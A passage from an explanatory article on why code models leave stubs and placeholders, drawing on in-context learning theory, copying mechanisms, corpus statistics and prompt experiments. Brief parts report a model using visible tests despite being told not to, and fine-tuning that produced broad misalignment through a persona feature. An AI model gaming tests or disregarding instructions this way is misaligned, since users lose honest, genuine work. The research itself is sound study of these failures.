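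The proof also assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept appears in the training data. The separator between examples, such as a new line, must not be much more likely under one concept than another. The start of each example must resemble what normally follows a separator, and the prompt must be possible under the right concept. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes later work that relaxes some of these conditions. One analysis it covers bounds the error by log(N)/τ, where N is the number of mixture components and τ is the context length.

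To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic corpus of 1,000 documents from five concepts, about 10 million tokens in total. They trained transformers, the design behind GPT models, and LSTMs, an older type of network. Both learned from examples in the prompt, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50, transformers with 4, 12 and 16 layers reached 60%, 81% and 85% accuracy. The two larger transformers had the same loss on held-out text, so loss alone did not explain their difference in accuracy.

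In-context learning disappeared when the training data covered a single concept, or consisted of random sequences that contained every possible transition between tokens. It also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts. These controls support the theory, and the last one suggests that if a corpus contains no finished solutions of some kind, a prompt may have no suitable document type to select.

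The experiment shows that next-token training can teach a model to infer a concept when the corpus mixes a few clear ones. Real text is messier, and even in this simple setting the fit was imperfect. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, whereas the order of earlier functions makes no difference in the stub calculation above.

### Authors, simulations and personas

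Other writers describe the hidden variable as an author or a character. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argued that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of the text's likely author, such as beliefs and goals, and that these inferences shape what it writes next. The corpus has many authors who disagree, so on his view the model as a whole has no single set of beliefs, but it can represent those of a particular author when the context points to one. The model would then write a stub when it infers an author who would leave one, perhaps a teacher setting homework or a programmer planning to return later.

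The pseudonymous writer Janus drew a different distinction in *Simulators*, an essay from the same year, between a GPT model, the *simulator*, and the characters and processes it produces, the *simulacra*. The prompt sets the starting conditions, and the model continues the text from there. The same simulator can produce a careless simulacrum or an expert one, so a stub is poor evidence of what the model can do under another prompt.

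*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) applies these ideas to assistants. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) offers some evidence of such characters inside models. It reports that training GPT-4o on bad answers in one narrow area made it behave badly on unrelated questions, and it traces much of this to an internal feature that was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Strengthening the feature brought out the bad behaviour, and weakening it reduced the behaviour.

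That experiment studied harmful behaviour, and nobody has shown that a "teacher writing a worksheet" feature controls whether a model writes stubs. Persona accounts are easy to fit after the fact, because we can imagine an author for almost any output. They are useful here only if they predict in advance which prompts produce more stubs.

### Copying as a rival explanation

A model could also repeat nearby text without representing the document's type. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes *induction heads*, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely. If `pass` followed the closing quotation marks of one docstring, an induction head would make `pass` more likely after the next docstring too. The evidence that these heads cause in-context learning was strongest for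 small models. Izzo notes that induction heads can make sensible predictions even on partly random text unlike anything in the corpus, which corpus frequencies alone cannot explain.

Both accounts predict more stubs after a stub. They disagree when a prompt contains evidence about the document type without a stub to copy, or a stub that says little about the type:

| Change to the prompt | If the model infers a document type | If the model copies |
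|---|---|---|
| An exercise heading, with no stub | More stubs | No change |
| An earlier stub that uses `raise NotImplementedError` | More stubs in every form, including `pass` | More of that exact line only |
| A `pass` inside an error handler in an obviously finished file | Almost no change | More uses of `pass` |

Some evidence suggests that copying is not the whole explanation. Li and colleagues raised StarCoder's scores by adding a line to the prompt that presented the file as a correct solution, and this line contained no program to copy.

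Other results favour copying. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies agents, which here are small language models that act by calling software tools. The agents tended to repeat a call that had just failed. When the surrounding software replaced the text of the failed call with a description of what went wrong, the probability of repeating it fell by a factor of more than 500,000 (13.22 nats in log-probability). The agents still had the diagnosis, so the exact wording of the call was the main cause of the repetition. When an error message quoted the call a second time, as Python's error reports do by default, repetition became about twice as likely. An instruction not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect.

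Repetition also occurs in larger models. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave seven models with 2 to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice science questions after a conversation in which the assistant appeared to have given the same wrong answer several times. The researchers had picked that wrong answer at random. After ten such turns, 75% to 99% of each model's mistakes matched the planted answer, compared with about 33% if the models had chosen among the three wrong options at random. If the earlier turns had only made mistakes more likely in general, there would be no reason for the mistakes to favor one wrong option so strongly.

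The same team showed models a correct program for each of five coding problems. After seeing the program five times as its own earlier answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote just one program across all 50 samples for each of three problems. Without the example, it had written 13, 3 and 27 different programs for those problems. Across the models, only about 20% of samples matched the supplied program exactly, and many of the others were variations on it or different solutions.

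These results don't rule out document inference, because repetitive documents are also a document type. A conversation in which someone has given the same answer ten times is likely to contain it an eleventh time. Olsson and colleagues found heads that match similar patterns as well as identical tokens, and such heads could be part of how a model infers a document's type. The `NotImplementedError` test is more informative than simple repetition because the wording changes while the kind of gap stays the same.

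Instructions are a weak defence under either account, because the unwanted text remains in the prompt. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five models 148 difficult programming tasks. The models solved 15.5% to 24.4% of the tasks at the first attempt without the tests in the prompt, and 37.2% to 54.7% with the full tests visible, including under prompts that forbade using them. The researchers attribute this to a drive to succeed at tasks that models acquire in pretraining. Since the pretraining loss does not reward success, a simpler explanation is that the tests contain names and expected values that help predict the code.

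### Why one placeholder leads to another

Under teacher forcing, the original author wrote any earlier stub, so it is evidence about the document. When the model generates text, its own output takes the place of the author's. It may write its first stub by chance, but that stub affects the next prediction just as an author's would. In the worked example, one accidental stub raises the chance of another from 22% to 65%.

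If the model's probabilities were exactly right, this effect would group stubs together without making them more common overall. When the first function has a working body, the chance that the second is a stub falls to 10%, and averaging over the two cases gives 22% again. Two functions in the same file would both be stubs 14% of the time, compared with 5% if they were independent. However, the overall rate can rise if the model makes slips that the people who wrote its training data would not have made. Each slip makes a careless document seem more likely, so the model writes more carelessly.

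In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect, which they call *self-conditioning*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

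To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. With a fully correct history, any loss of accuracy at turn 100 had to come from the length of the context. As they increased the share of errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Very large models, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but they also got worse when it contained errors.

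Simple copying explains this result less well than it explains repeated tool calls, because the correct total changes at every turn. The team's explanation is close to document inference. They suggest that the model continues its context in the most likely way, and that a transcript full of errors is likely to contain more of them. Wrong totals might also disrupt the model's arithmetic in some other way. The task involved sums and had no placeholders, so the result supports the general mechanism but does not measure how often one stub leads to another.

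Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task more than to continue the text, and the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context. The team read the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their previous answers.

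Hiding older turns also helped models that did not reason first, but this only works if the task does not depend on what happened earlier. Asking models to check their previous answers gave mixed results, since the checks used up context and had their own errors. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models on planted errors followed by corrections, but the models often repeated a mistake even after catching it. A user who gets an unwanted stub would therefore probably do better to delete it before asking again than to leave it in the conversation and complain.

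Sinha and colleagues also reviewed published records of failed agent runs by hand. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks; 33% on a simulated shopping site; and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. The estimates are rough because deciding whether an earlier step was wrong often takes judgement in open-ended tasks, and an agent may also repeat itself because it has found no better option.

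## How much of the training text is itself unfinished

The stub rates in the worked examples so far, such as 22% after a bare signature, are invented. The real rates matter because imitation can only explain frequent stubs if programmers often left stubs in similar places. Nobody appears to have published the most useful figure, the share of functions in a training corpus that have no working body. Researchers have instead measured how much public code runs and how many comments mention missing work, which gives a rough idea of that share.

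### What goes into a code corpus

Most of StarCoder's training text came from *The Stack* (2022), a collection of more than 3 terabytes of source code under licences that allow reuse. Besides source files, the training text includes Markdown documentation, HTML pages, Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix code, notes and results) and GitHub issues, where people report bugs and request features. Much of this is incomplete by nature. An issue may describe code that nobody has written yet, and a documentation page may show only the two lines that call a library. The Microsoft team behind phi-1, a small code model, also complained that raw source files often depend on other files.

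The filters for such corpora mostly check a file's form. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), which describes the next version of the corpus, removed files with more than 100,000 lines and most files with very long lines. It kept HTML pages only if at least 20% of the file was visible text. It kept plain text files only if their names contained "requirement" or were "readme", "notes", "todo", "description" or "cmakelists". This rule was meant to find text related to code, but a file called "todo" usually lists unfinished work.

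*OpenCoder* (2024), which documents an open code model and its training data, describes a filter that dropped any file in which more than 1% of lines resembled "you code here", "TODO" or "FIXME". The team had found that such lines recur excessively in the data, and they argued that this makes a model more likely to write placeholders where it should write code. This is the imitation explanation, from people who had inspected a large corpus, but they don't report how many files they removed. The rule is strict for short files, since one "TODO" excludes a 50-line file, while a 500-line file can have five.

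The placeholder rule does not cover a bare `pass`. Another of the team's rules drops Python files with more than one function for every five lines, because functions that short contain little logic. This rule would usually drop a file of two-line stubs, but it would keep a worksheet with a long docstring in each stub.

Removing duplicates also affects how much of the training text is unfinished. The OpenCoder team kept 30 million of about 486 million Python files on GitHub after discarding identical and nearly identical ones. If thousands of students upload the same blank assignment, this step removes most of the copies. A count of templates on GitHub could therefore greatly overstate their share of the training text.

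### Why working software contains stubs

Teachers who publish programming exercises usually provide a signature, a description, perhaps some examples, and a line such as "your code here" in place of the answer. Students copy the template and may fill in only some of it. These files matter out of proportion to their number because a HumanEval prompt also has a signature followed by an English description with examples.

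Many other stubs belong to finished programs. An *abstract method* sets the name and inputs of a function in a general class and leaves the body to more specific classes. In Python, the abstract method's body is often `pass` or `raise NotImplementedError`. An interface file lists the functions a library offers so that other software can check calls to them. Python's interface files have three dots in place of each body. A programmer who needs a new type of error may write `class ParseError(Exception): pass`, which is complete because the type needs only a name.

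Software cannot easily tell these cases from missing work. *Are We Building on the Rock?* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined four datasets that pair functions with comments, and listed "empty function" among twelve kinds of noise. Its example is a Java method, `end()`, with an empty body and the comment "Specifies the behaviour of the automaton in its end state". The paper treats the method as unimplemented, but the programmer may have meant other classes to supply the behaviour. The programmer's intention makes little difference to next-token prediction, because in both cases the text shows a description followed by no code.

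Shi and colleagues found noise in 31% to 66% of each dataset. These totals include duplicated code, cut-off sentences and leftover web formatting, so they are a poor measure of how common stubs are.

### How much public code runs

Testing whether code runs is easier than testing whether it is complete. In *From Query to Usable Code*, Yang, Hussain and Lopes (2016) tested about 3 million snippets from accepted answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They first checked whether each snippet *parsed*, meaning it followed the grammar of its language. Of the snippets that parsed, they ran the ones in JavaScript and Python and compiled the ones in Java and C#, translating them into a form a computer can execute.

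*Geographic Variation in Stack Overflow Code Quality* (2026) gives newer figures for snippets by users in the United States. The figures cover whether snippets in five languages parse and whether Java snippets compile.

| Language | Parsed, 2016 study | Ran or compiled, 2016 study | Parsed, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 76% | 26% ran | 69% |
| JavaScript | 66% | 20% ran | 70% |
| Java | 4% | 1% compiled | 53% |
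| C# | 16% | 0.1% compiled | not covered |
| Ruby | not covered | not covered | 56% |
| SQL | not covered | not covered | 46% |

Java and C# did badly in the older study partly because they require code to sit inside a larger structure. For example, the parser rejected `List<?> list = (List<?>) object;`, a sensible line of Java, because no class surrounded it. The rise in Java's parsing rate from 4% to 53% is too large to come from tidier posts alone. The two studies probably selected snippets differently or used parsers with different tolerance for fragments. Even in 2026, fewer than 5% of Java snippets compiled.

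The most common problem in the Python snippets that parsed but did not run was an undefined name. This is the "fragment with missing context" in the table of unfinished output, and it was common in accepted answers.

Files that programmers share as whole scripts run successfully about as rarely. Horton and Parnin (2018), in *Gistable*, collected 10,259 Python *gists*, short files published on GitHub, each with at least one star from another user. They ran every gist in a fresh installation of Python 2.7, and 24.4% finished without an error. Another 52.4% stopped because they needed a package that wasn't installed. Only 8.3% stopped at an undefined name, though a script that stops at a missing package never reaches any later errors.

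Horton and Parnin then used software that guessed package names from the failing gists' import lines and installed those packages. This made 1,294 more gists run, bringing the total to 37%, without changing the code. The Python version also mattered, since only 14% of the gists ran at the first attempt under Python 3.6. Many of the gists that failed at first had nothing missing from their text.

Notebooks have the same problem on a larger scale. João Felipe Pimentel and colleagues (2019) collected 1.4 million of them from GitHub repositories dated January 2013 to April 2018, according to *ReproduceMeGit* (2020). In that study, 24% of notebooks ran and 4% reproduced their earlier results, according to *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026).

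Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025), in *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, repeated the exercise with 42,546 notebooks from repositories with at least four stars. Popularity did not help much, as 81.5% still failed. The most common causes were missing data files and missing packages. The researchers classed 21.3% as having errors that they could not repair by restoring the right files, packages or order of steps. (The paper is inconsistent about whether this is a share of all notebooks or of those that failed.)

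Two of their examples show how much the reason for a failure matters. One notebook, which demonstrates a method for sorting data into classes, stopped at its second step because a spreadsheet was missing. All 24 steps ran with an artificial spreadsheet in its place. The other notebook, from a set of deep-learning course materials, was described in its own text as providing a function called `softmax`, but the function was nowhere in it. The saved results looked correct because the author's computer still had the function in memory when the notebook ran.

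A model trained on the first notebook sees a complete program. The second calls a function that its author promises in the text but never defines, so a model trained on it could learn to do the same. Both notebooks count as failures in the headline figure.

### How common TODO comments are

Programmers sometimes state in a comment that their code is incomplete or a temporary fix, which researchers call *self-admitted technical debt*. *Comments or Issues* (2024) searched 190 popular repositories for comments with "TODO", "fixme", "hack" or "workaround" and found 74,306 in 182 repositories, an average of about 400 each. The average may be higher than usual because the researchers had picked projects that already used labels such as "tech debt".

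Only a small share of code comments admit technical debt. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, ran an automatic detector on 477 Python repositories. It flagged 3.95% of comments in software built around language models and 4.10% in other machine-learning software. An earlier study that they replicated found about half as much debt in ordinary Python projects as in machine-learning ones.

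When the team read 377 of the flagged comments from the language-model projects, 44% were false alarms. If that rate holds for the rest, the true share in these projects is about 2%. *TODO* (2026) found the usual keywords in 1.47% of 6,540 comments that mention AI tools, and cites 1.86% from earlier work. *MAT* (2019) reports a higher figure, 7.23%, but licence notices, automatic comments and most documentation had already been removed from its data, so the percentage is of a smaller total.

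Unfinished work can seem much more common when counted by project than by amount of text. *An Exploratory Study on the Occurrence of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (2023) found comments in which developers admit to technical debt in 43% of 35,982 open-source Android apps. About two-thirds of those apps had five or fewer such comments, so the comments can appear in a large share of projects while making up only a small part of their text.

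A "TODO" comment doesn't always mark a missing function. The code beneath "TODO: make this faster", for example, may already work. *What Makes a Good TODO Comment?* (2025) labelled 2,863 TODO comments from 53 popular repositories and found that 40% did not name a specific task.

A model may learn a stronger link between "TODO" and missing code than these percentages suggest, because programmers tend to delete the comment once they have done the work. *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (2025) built a benchmark from changes in which a developer replaced a "TODO" or "FIXME" comment with code. Most corpora contain only one version of each file, so the "TODO" comments in them mainly mark unfinished work, and a model would seldom see "TODO: sort the list" directly above code that sorts the list.

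Old comments also remain in the code. Selvanayagam and colleagues found that developers in the language-model projects removed about half of all debt comments over time, but only 4.2% of those that were the first in their file.

### The missing count of stubs

Nguyen Manh, Le Hai and colleagues (2023) come closest to directly counting unfinished text in The Stack. For *The Vault*, they extracted functions and classes in ten programming languages, paired each with the comment that describes it, and applied thirteen cleaning rules. The rule for work-in-progress comments caught 0.002% of the pairs.

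This figure is only weak evidence against the imitation explanation, because it covers very little of the text that the explanation depends on. The rule applied only to descriptions of functions and classes, not to comments inside a body, where "TODO: handle an empty list" would normally be. A docstring that reads "Return the average of a list" is a finished description, even if the body below it is just `pass`.

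A proper count of stubs looks feasible. The cleaned data in *The Vault* covers 287 million functions that software has already extracted from their source files. Someone could count the bodies that contain only `pass`, three dots, a "not implemented" error or a placeholder comment. The count should treat abstract methods and interface files separately and report the rate for functions with a docstring, since those most resemble the prompts that users and benchmarks supply.

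Until someone does this, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that stubs and placeholders are common enough in public code for a model to learn them. The OpenCoder team thought them common enough to filter out. How often a stub follows a function's description is still unknown.

### Unfinished prose

Comparable measurements for prose are harder to find, partly because prose has no equivalent of running a program. Textbooks print exercises without solutions, or put the answers at the back, hundreds of pages away. Online bookshops show the first chapter, news sites show non-subscribers the opening paragraphs, and lecturers post outlines that make sense only with the lecture. A scientific abstract states findings without the evidence for them. All of these are finished documents that could serve as patterns for a skeleton answer.

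Izzo lists some of the strings that Pythia-12B predicted best. One is `ref-type="supplementary-`, a piece of markup that appears in scientific articles where the text refers to supplementary material. It occurs 6.4 million times in the Pile. A reader of such an article can open the material, but the model's training text may contain only the reference.

The other suggests the opposite. A sentence that ends in a full stop or question mark, followed by a blank line and "A:", occurs about 13 million times. The Pile stores pages from question-and-answer sites this way, so it contains a vast number of questions with an answer directly below. A base model that continues a question with more questions has therefore seen plenty of answered ones, and may be doing so because the prompt lacks their format.

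### Tracing an output back to its sources

Two methods can connect a model's output to its training text if the corpus is public. In the first, Izzo compares the model's predictions with next-token counts from the corpus, called the *empirical next-token distribution*. The software finds these counts with a *suffix array*, an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a string next to each other, so the software can count them without reading the whole corpus.

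When a context ends with a docstring, the counts show how often programmers wrote `pass` next. A researcher could compare that rate with the model's probability for `pass`. A close match across many contexts would be good evidence that the model is imitating its training text. If the model wrote `pass` far more often than the programmers did, the excess would need another explanation.

However, choosing the context is difficult. Most passages of 20 or more tokens occur only once in the Pile, so the counts give 100% to whatever token came next. Short contexts have reliable counts, but the models fit many of them badly. For example, the Java code `@Expose` followed by `private String` occurs 14,151 times, before many different variable names. On a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 means no overlap, Pythia-12B's predictions were 0.79 away from the corpus frequencies. The method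 also covers only one token at a time, which suits `pass` but not a business plan with empty headings.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from the output instead. It finds the longest passages in a model's reply that appear word for word in the training data, again with a suffix array, and ranks the documents containing them by how well their vocabulary matches. The name comes from OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

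Exact matching works well for stock phrases such as "Insert code here", but poorly for code that differs only in its names. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this by renaming the variables in pieces of code and searching for the originals. The exact-matching tool OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on pieces of 7 tokens. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it fell about 30 to 45 percentage points behind on a measure of how high the true source ranked, because each new name broke the text into shorter matches that many documents share. Exact matching would have the same problem with a stub under a function with an unusual name.

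A match also does not show that a document caused the output. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B. About 86% of the matching words were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the final decision, so the matches did little to explain the model's decisions. Similarly, "your code here" would match many worksheets, which would show where a model could have learned the phrase but not why it wrote it when a user wanted a program.

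Nobody appears to have published work using either method to trace a placeholder to the training text. A useful study would combine them, using exact matches to find the stock phrases and next-token counts to test whether the model writes each phrase about as often as it appears in similar contexts in the corpus.

### From document counts to output rates

The executability figures can both overstate and understate how much code is unfinished. Yang and colleagues tested only snippets from answers that the asker had accepted. The asker already had the rest of the program and needed only the missing line, so the snippet was complete for them even if it crashed when a researcher ran it alone. The same snippet becomes a fragment when a model gives it to someone who asked for a whole program. A file that contains only `def average(numbers): pass`, on the other hand, parses and runs without an error,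 so it would pass all of these tests.

Even an exact count of stubs would not directly give the rate at which a model writes them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a corpus has 1,000 files. Twenty are exercise sheets with 15 stubs each. The other 980 are source files with ten functions each, and 1% of those functions are stubs. Exercise sheets then make up 2% of the files, and stubs make up 398 of the 10,100 functions, or 3.9%.

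Now suppose that every function on the exercise sheets has a description with worked examples, but only 5% of functions in the source files do, and that 1% of those are stubs, as before. That leaves 300 functions from the sheets, all stubs, and 490 from the source files, about 5 of them stubs. The stub rate after a description with worked examples is therefore 305 out of 790, or 39%. For such prompts, a model that fitted this corpus would write stubs at ten times the overall rate, before temperature or post-training changed it.

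## Experiments that change the prompt

To test whether the text around a task causes unfinished output, researchers can change that text while keeping the task the same. Three teams did so between 2021 and 2023 with Codex, CodeGen and StarCoder. These models were trained mainly to predict code rather than to follow instructions, which makes them suitable for testing the imitation explanation. However, they are far weaker than the assistants people use in 2026.

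### Stubs under an ordinary prompt

Chen and colleagues (2021) print eight random HumanEval problems in their appendix, each with eight random samples from the largest Codex model at a temperature of 0.8. Three of the 64 samples have no working body. One was meant to check whether a number is prime, and contains only the comment "TODO: implement this function" and `pass`. The other two, one just `pass` and the other a bare `return`, were meant to add up the numbers with at most two digits among the first k items of a list.

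With the same prompt and temperature, Codex passed every test in three of eight samples for the prime-number function and one of eight for the list function. Inability is therefore a poor explanation for the prime-number stub, but a better one for the list function.

Template phrases also appear above real attempts. Besides the "CODE GOES HERE" sample, one sample opens with "Write your code here" and continues with a calculation that fails. Another sample, for counting even and odd palindromes, calls `is_palindrome`, `is_odd` and `is_even` without defining any of them. A stop sequence may have cut off the definitions.

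Three stubs in 64 samples is about 5%, but two of them come from the same problem, so the estimate is very rough. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) covers all 164 HumanEval problems. With ordinary prompts, a version of Codex that OpenAI offered to outside developers wrote `pass` in 9.7% of its programs. Some of those programs may have worked, since `pass` can also fill an empty branch in finished code.

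CodeGen, a model from Salesforce, never wrote `pass` in the same test. This seems to conflict with the StarCoder team's report that every model they evaluated, including a larger CodeGen, produced some effectively empty solutions. The difference could come from how the two teams generated code. Jones and Steinhardt used *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token, so a stub with a 20% probability would never appear if some other start was more likely. The StarCoder team drew 200 random samples per problem. They also counted comments such as "Insert code here", which a search for `pass` would miss.

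### A file name that promises a solution

Li and colleagues tried to stop StarCoder from writing empty solutions by adding the same lines to the top of every HumanEval prompt. After trying a few versions, they chose a file name, `solutions/solution_1.py`, followed by the comment "Here is the correct implementation of the code exercise". StarCoder's first-attempt score rose from 33.6% to 40.8%, equivalent to solving about 12 more of the 164 problems.

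StarCoder had a good chance to learn what file names mean, because during training the team added the file's name above the code with a probability of 20%. They did the same for the repository's name and a rough count of its GitHub stars. A file in a "solutions" folder is likely to contain solutions. The comment also presents the file as the answer, although the word "exercise" might suggest a worksheet. If the model infers a document type from its prompt, these lines should make an answer key more likely than a blank template.

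Raymond Li's slides for a talk about the project, *Open and responsible development of Large Language Models for code*, list the comment "solution here" as a common failure and the added lines as the fix. But an earlier version of the *StarCoder paper* reports that the same lines lowered StarCoder's score on MBPP, a second set of short Python problems.

| Model | Problems | Without the added lines | With them |
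|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | HumanEval | 33.6% | 40.8% |
| StarCoder | MBPP | 52.7% | 49.5% |
| StarCoderBase | HumanEval | 30.4% | Almost no change |
| CodeGen-16B-Mono | HumanEval | 29.3% | 28.1% |

CodeGen received only the comment, because its training format had no place for a file name.

The team did not publish how often StarCoder wrote stubs with or without the added lines, but the scores allow a rough calculation. If the lines did nothing except turn stubs into real attempts, at least 7.2% of the original samples must have been stubs, and every replacement must have been correct. If the replacements passed only as often as StarCoder's other attempts, the share of stubs s must satisfy

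33.6 / (1 − s) = 40.8

which gives about 18%. Li and colleagues mention "several cases" of empty solutions, which sounds like less than one in five. The added lines may therefore have improved some programs that already had a body.

Temperature could also explain part of the gain. The run with the added lines used a temperature of 0.1, while the original run used 0.2. If `pass` has a probability of 30%, one working body's first token has 40%, and many unlikely tokens share the rest, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.1 would reduce stubs from about 19% to 5% with no change to the prompt. If the first two probabilities were swapped, the same change would raise stubs from 81% to 95%. CodeGen also ran at 0.1 with the comment, and its score fell slightly, so a lower temperature does not help every model. Running StarCoder at 0.1 without the added lines would separate the effect of temperature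 from that of the prompt.

The gain may also be partly specific to HumanEval's 164 problems, because the team tried several prompts on them and reported the one that raised the score. The lower score on MBPP is consistent with this.

StarCoderBase's lack of improvement is harder to explain. StarCoder is StarCoderBase trained on another 35 billion tokens of Python, and both had the same training format. If learning what a "solutions" folder contains were enough, StarCoderBase should have improved too. The extra Python may have made StarCoder write more stubs, which left more for the added lines to fix, or it may have taught StarCoder more about such files. The published scores cannot distinguish these possibilities.

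Results can also differ greatly between versions of the same model. When Li and colleagues tested StarCoderBase on problems in R, it solved a simple string-length problem in all 200 samples after 800 billion tokens of training, but in only 6 of 200 after a trillion. The team read R programs from several stages of training and attributed the failures to small mistakes, not missing function bodies. R had little training data, so Python scores are probably steadier, but a prompt that suits one version of a model may not suit the next.

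Li and colleagues also prompted StarCoder with a completely different kind of document, a long series of example conversations in which a technical assistant answers programming questions. Without any training on instructions, the model became what they call a "somewhat capable yet brittle" assistant. Its replies could still miss the request. When asked to list the prime numbers between 20 and 30, it wrote a working program that collects them in a list but never prints the list.

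For notebooks, the team could more directly force the model to predict an output by forbidding the single special token that StarCoder's training format uses to mark a code cell with no output. Stubs are harder to forbid, because a model that cannot write `pass` can still write `return` or a placeholder comment, and some working programs need `pass`.

### An unrelated stub before the problem

Jones and Steinhardt tried to make the output worse by placing an unrelated function above the problem that the model had to solve. The function had the signature and docstring of a random HumanEval problem and a one-line body. They tested five different lines as the body and checked whether the same line appeared in the model's answer.

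| Body of the unrelated function | Model | Correct, ordinary prompt | Correct, with the extra function | Line appears, ordinary prompt | Line appears, with the extra function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `raise NotImplementedError` | Codex | 32.9% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 91.7% |
| | CodeGen | 25.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 79.3% |
| `pass` | Codex | 32.9% | 3.0% | 9.7% | 92.7% |
| | CodeGen | 25.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 78.7% |
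| `assert False` | Codex | 32.9% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 92.7% |
| | CodeGen | 25.6% | 4.2% | 0.1% | 72.6% |
| `return False` | Codex | 32.9% | 4.9% | 11.5% | 65.6% |
| | CodeGen | 25.6% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| `print("Hello world!")` | Codex | 32.9% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 62.2% |
| | CodeGen | 25.6% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 58.2% |

Both models solved a quarter to a third of the problems without a stub in the prompt, but almost none after a single stub was added. The failures were therefore not due to inability. This is the strongest experimental evidence that earlier text can cause stubs.

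Greedy decoding makes the effect look larger than it would under random sampling. If the extra function raised the probability of `pass` to just over 50% on every problem, greedy decoding would produce `pass` every time. The 92.7% result shows that `pass` became the most likely choice on nearly all problems, but the model may still have given working bodies a fair share of the probability. At a higher temperature, some samples would probably have contained a real attempt.

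Codex lost most of its score by repeating the line `pass`. Among the 7.3% of its programs that did not contain `pass`, as many as 41% may have been correct, which is no worse than its usual rate. But there were only about 12 such programs, and they may have been for easier problems. Repetition does not fully explain CodeGen's lower score. At most 10% of its programs without `pass` were correct, compared with 25.6% under ordinary prompts. Those programs may have contained other kinds of stub, but Jones and Steinhardt counted only the exact line.

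### How much of this is copying

The "Hello world" line is a useful control because it doesn't mark missing work. A programmer who leaves a function for later would usually write `pass` or raise an error, and has little reason to print a greeting. Codex still repeated the greeting in 62.2% of its programs, and CodeGen in 58.2%. Copying must therefore be at least part of why the models repeat stubs.

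Copying may not be the whole explanation, because a model that simply copied the previous function should repeat all five lines about equally often. On average, Codex repeated the three lines that suggest an unwritten function (`raise NotImplementedError`, `pass` and `assert False`) 92% of the time, and the other two 64% of the time. CodeGen's averages were 77% and 61%. How often Codex normally writes each line doesn't explain the difference either. With ordinary prompts it wrote `return False` in 11.5% of programs and `assert False` in none, but after the extra function it repeated `assert False` much more often than `return False`.

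The extra repetition would make sense if the model treated a stub as a sign of an unfinished file. It could also have occurred because a stub is compatible with any description, while `return False` conflicts with one that specifies a list or a number. Jones and Steinhardt note that both models repeated `return False` even when the signature indicated a different type of result, but such conflicts could still have reduced the copying.

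Counting how often the models answered `raise NotImplementedError` with `pass` would help distinguish copying from document inference, and would take little more than another search of the outputs.

A second experiment by Jones and Steinhardt shows that models also reuse parts of earlier code without copying all of it. The extra function now had the same signature as the real problem and began with the first lines of the correct solution, followed by a loop that printed each input. The real problem came next, with the same correct lines already filled in. When the prompt included at least one correct line, Codex wrote the start of the loop in 32% to 61% of its programs and the print statement in 26% to 44%. In 3% to 11% of all outputs, the loop was part of a program that worked.

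In another version, the extra function joined its inputs into a string called `tmp` and returned it. Codex wrote `return tmp` in 26% to 46% of its programs but copied the extra function exactly in only 7% to 12%. Codex can therefore repeat an unwanted line in a program that is otherwise original, which may explain why a "Write your code here" comment appears above a genuine attempt.

Some errors occur when the prompt contains no code to copy. Jones and Steinhardt asked Codex for functions that combine two steps, such as squaring numbers and adding them. Codex was correct for 50% of the combinations when the squaring or similar step came first, but only 17% when it came second. In 75% of the wrong programs, Codex put that step first anyway. Jones and Steinhardt believe this order is more common on GitHub, but they did not count, and they tested only twelve combinations. If they are right,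 Codex was reproducing the more common order from its training text even though the prompt asked for the other one.

Jones and Steinhardt suggest the same explanation for the stubs. Programs on GitHub may tend to continue with `pass` when the preceding function contains it, so a model that predicts GitHub code well would do the same. It is unclear whether newer models would repeat a stub. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated earlier code in the experiments by Nam and colleagues, but that code was correct.

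### Prompts that contain subtle bugs

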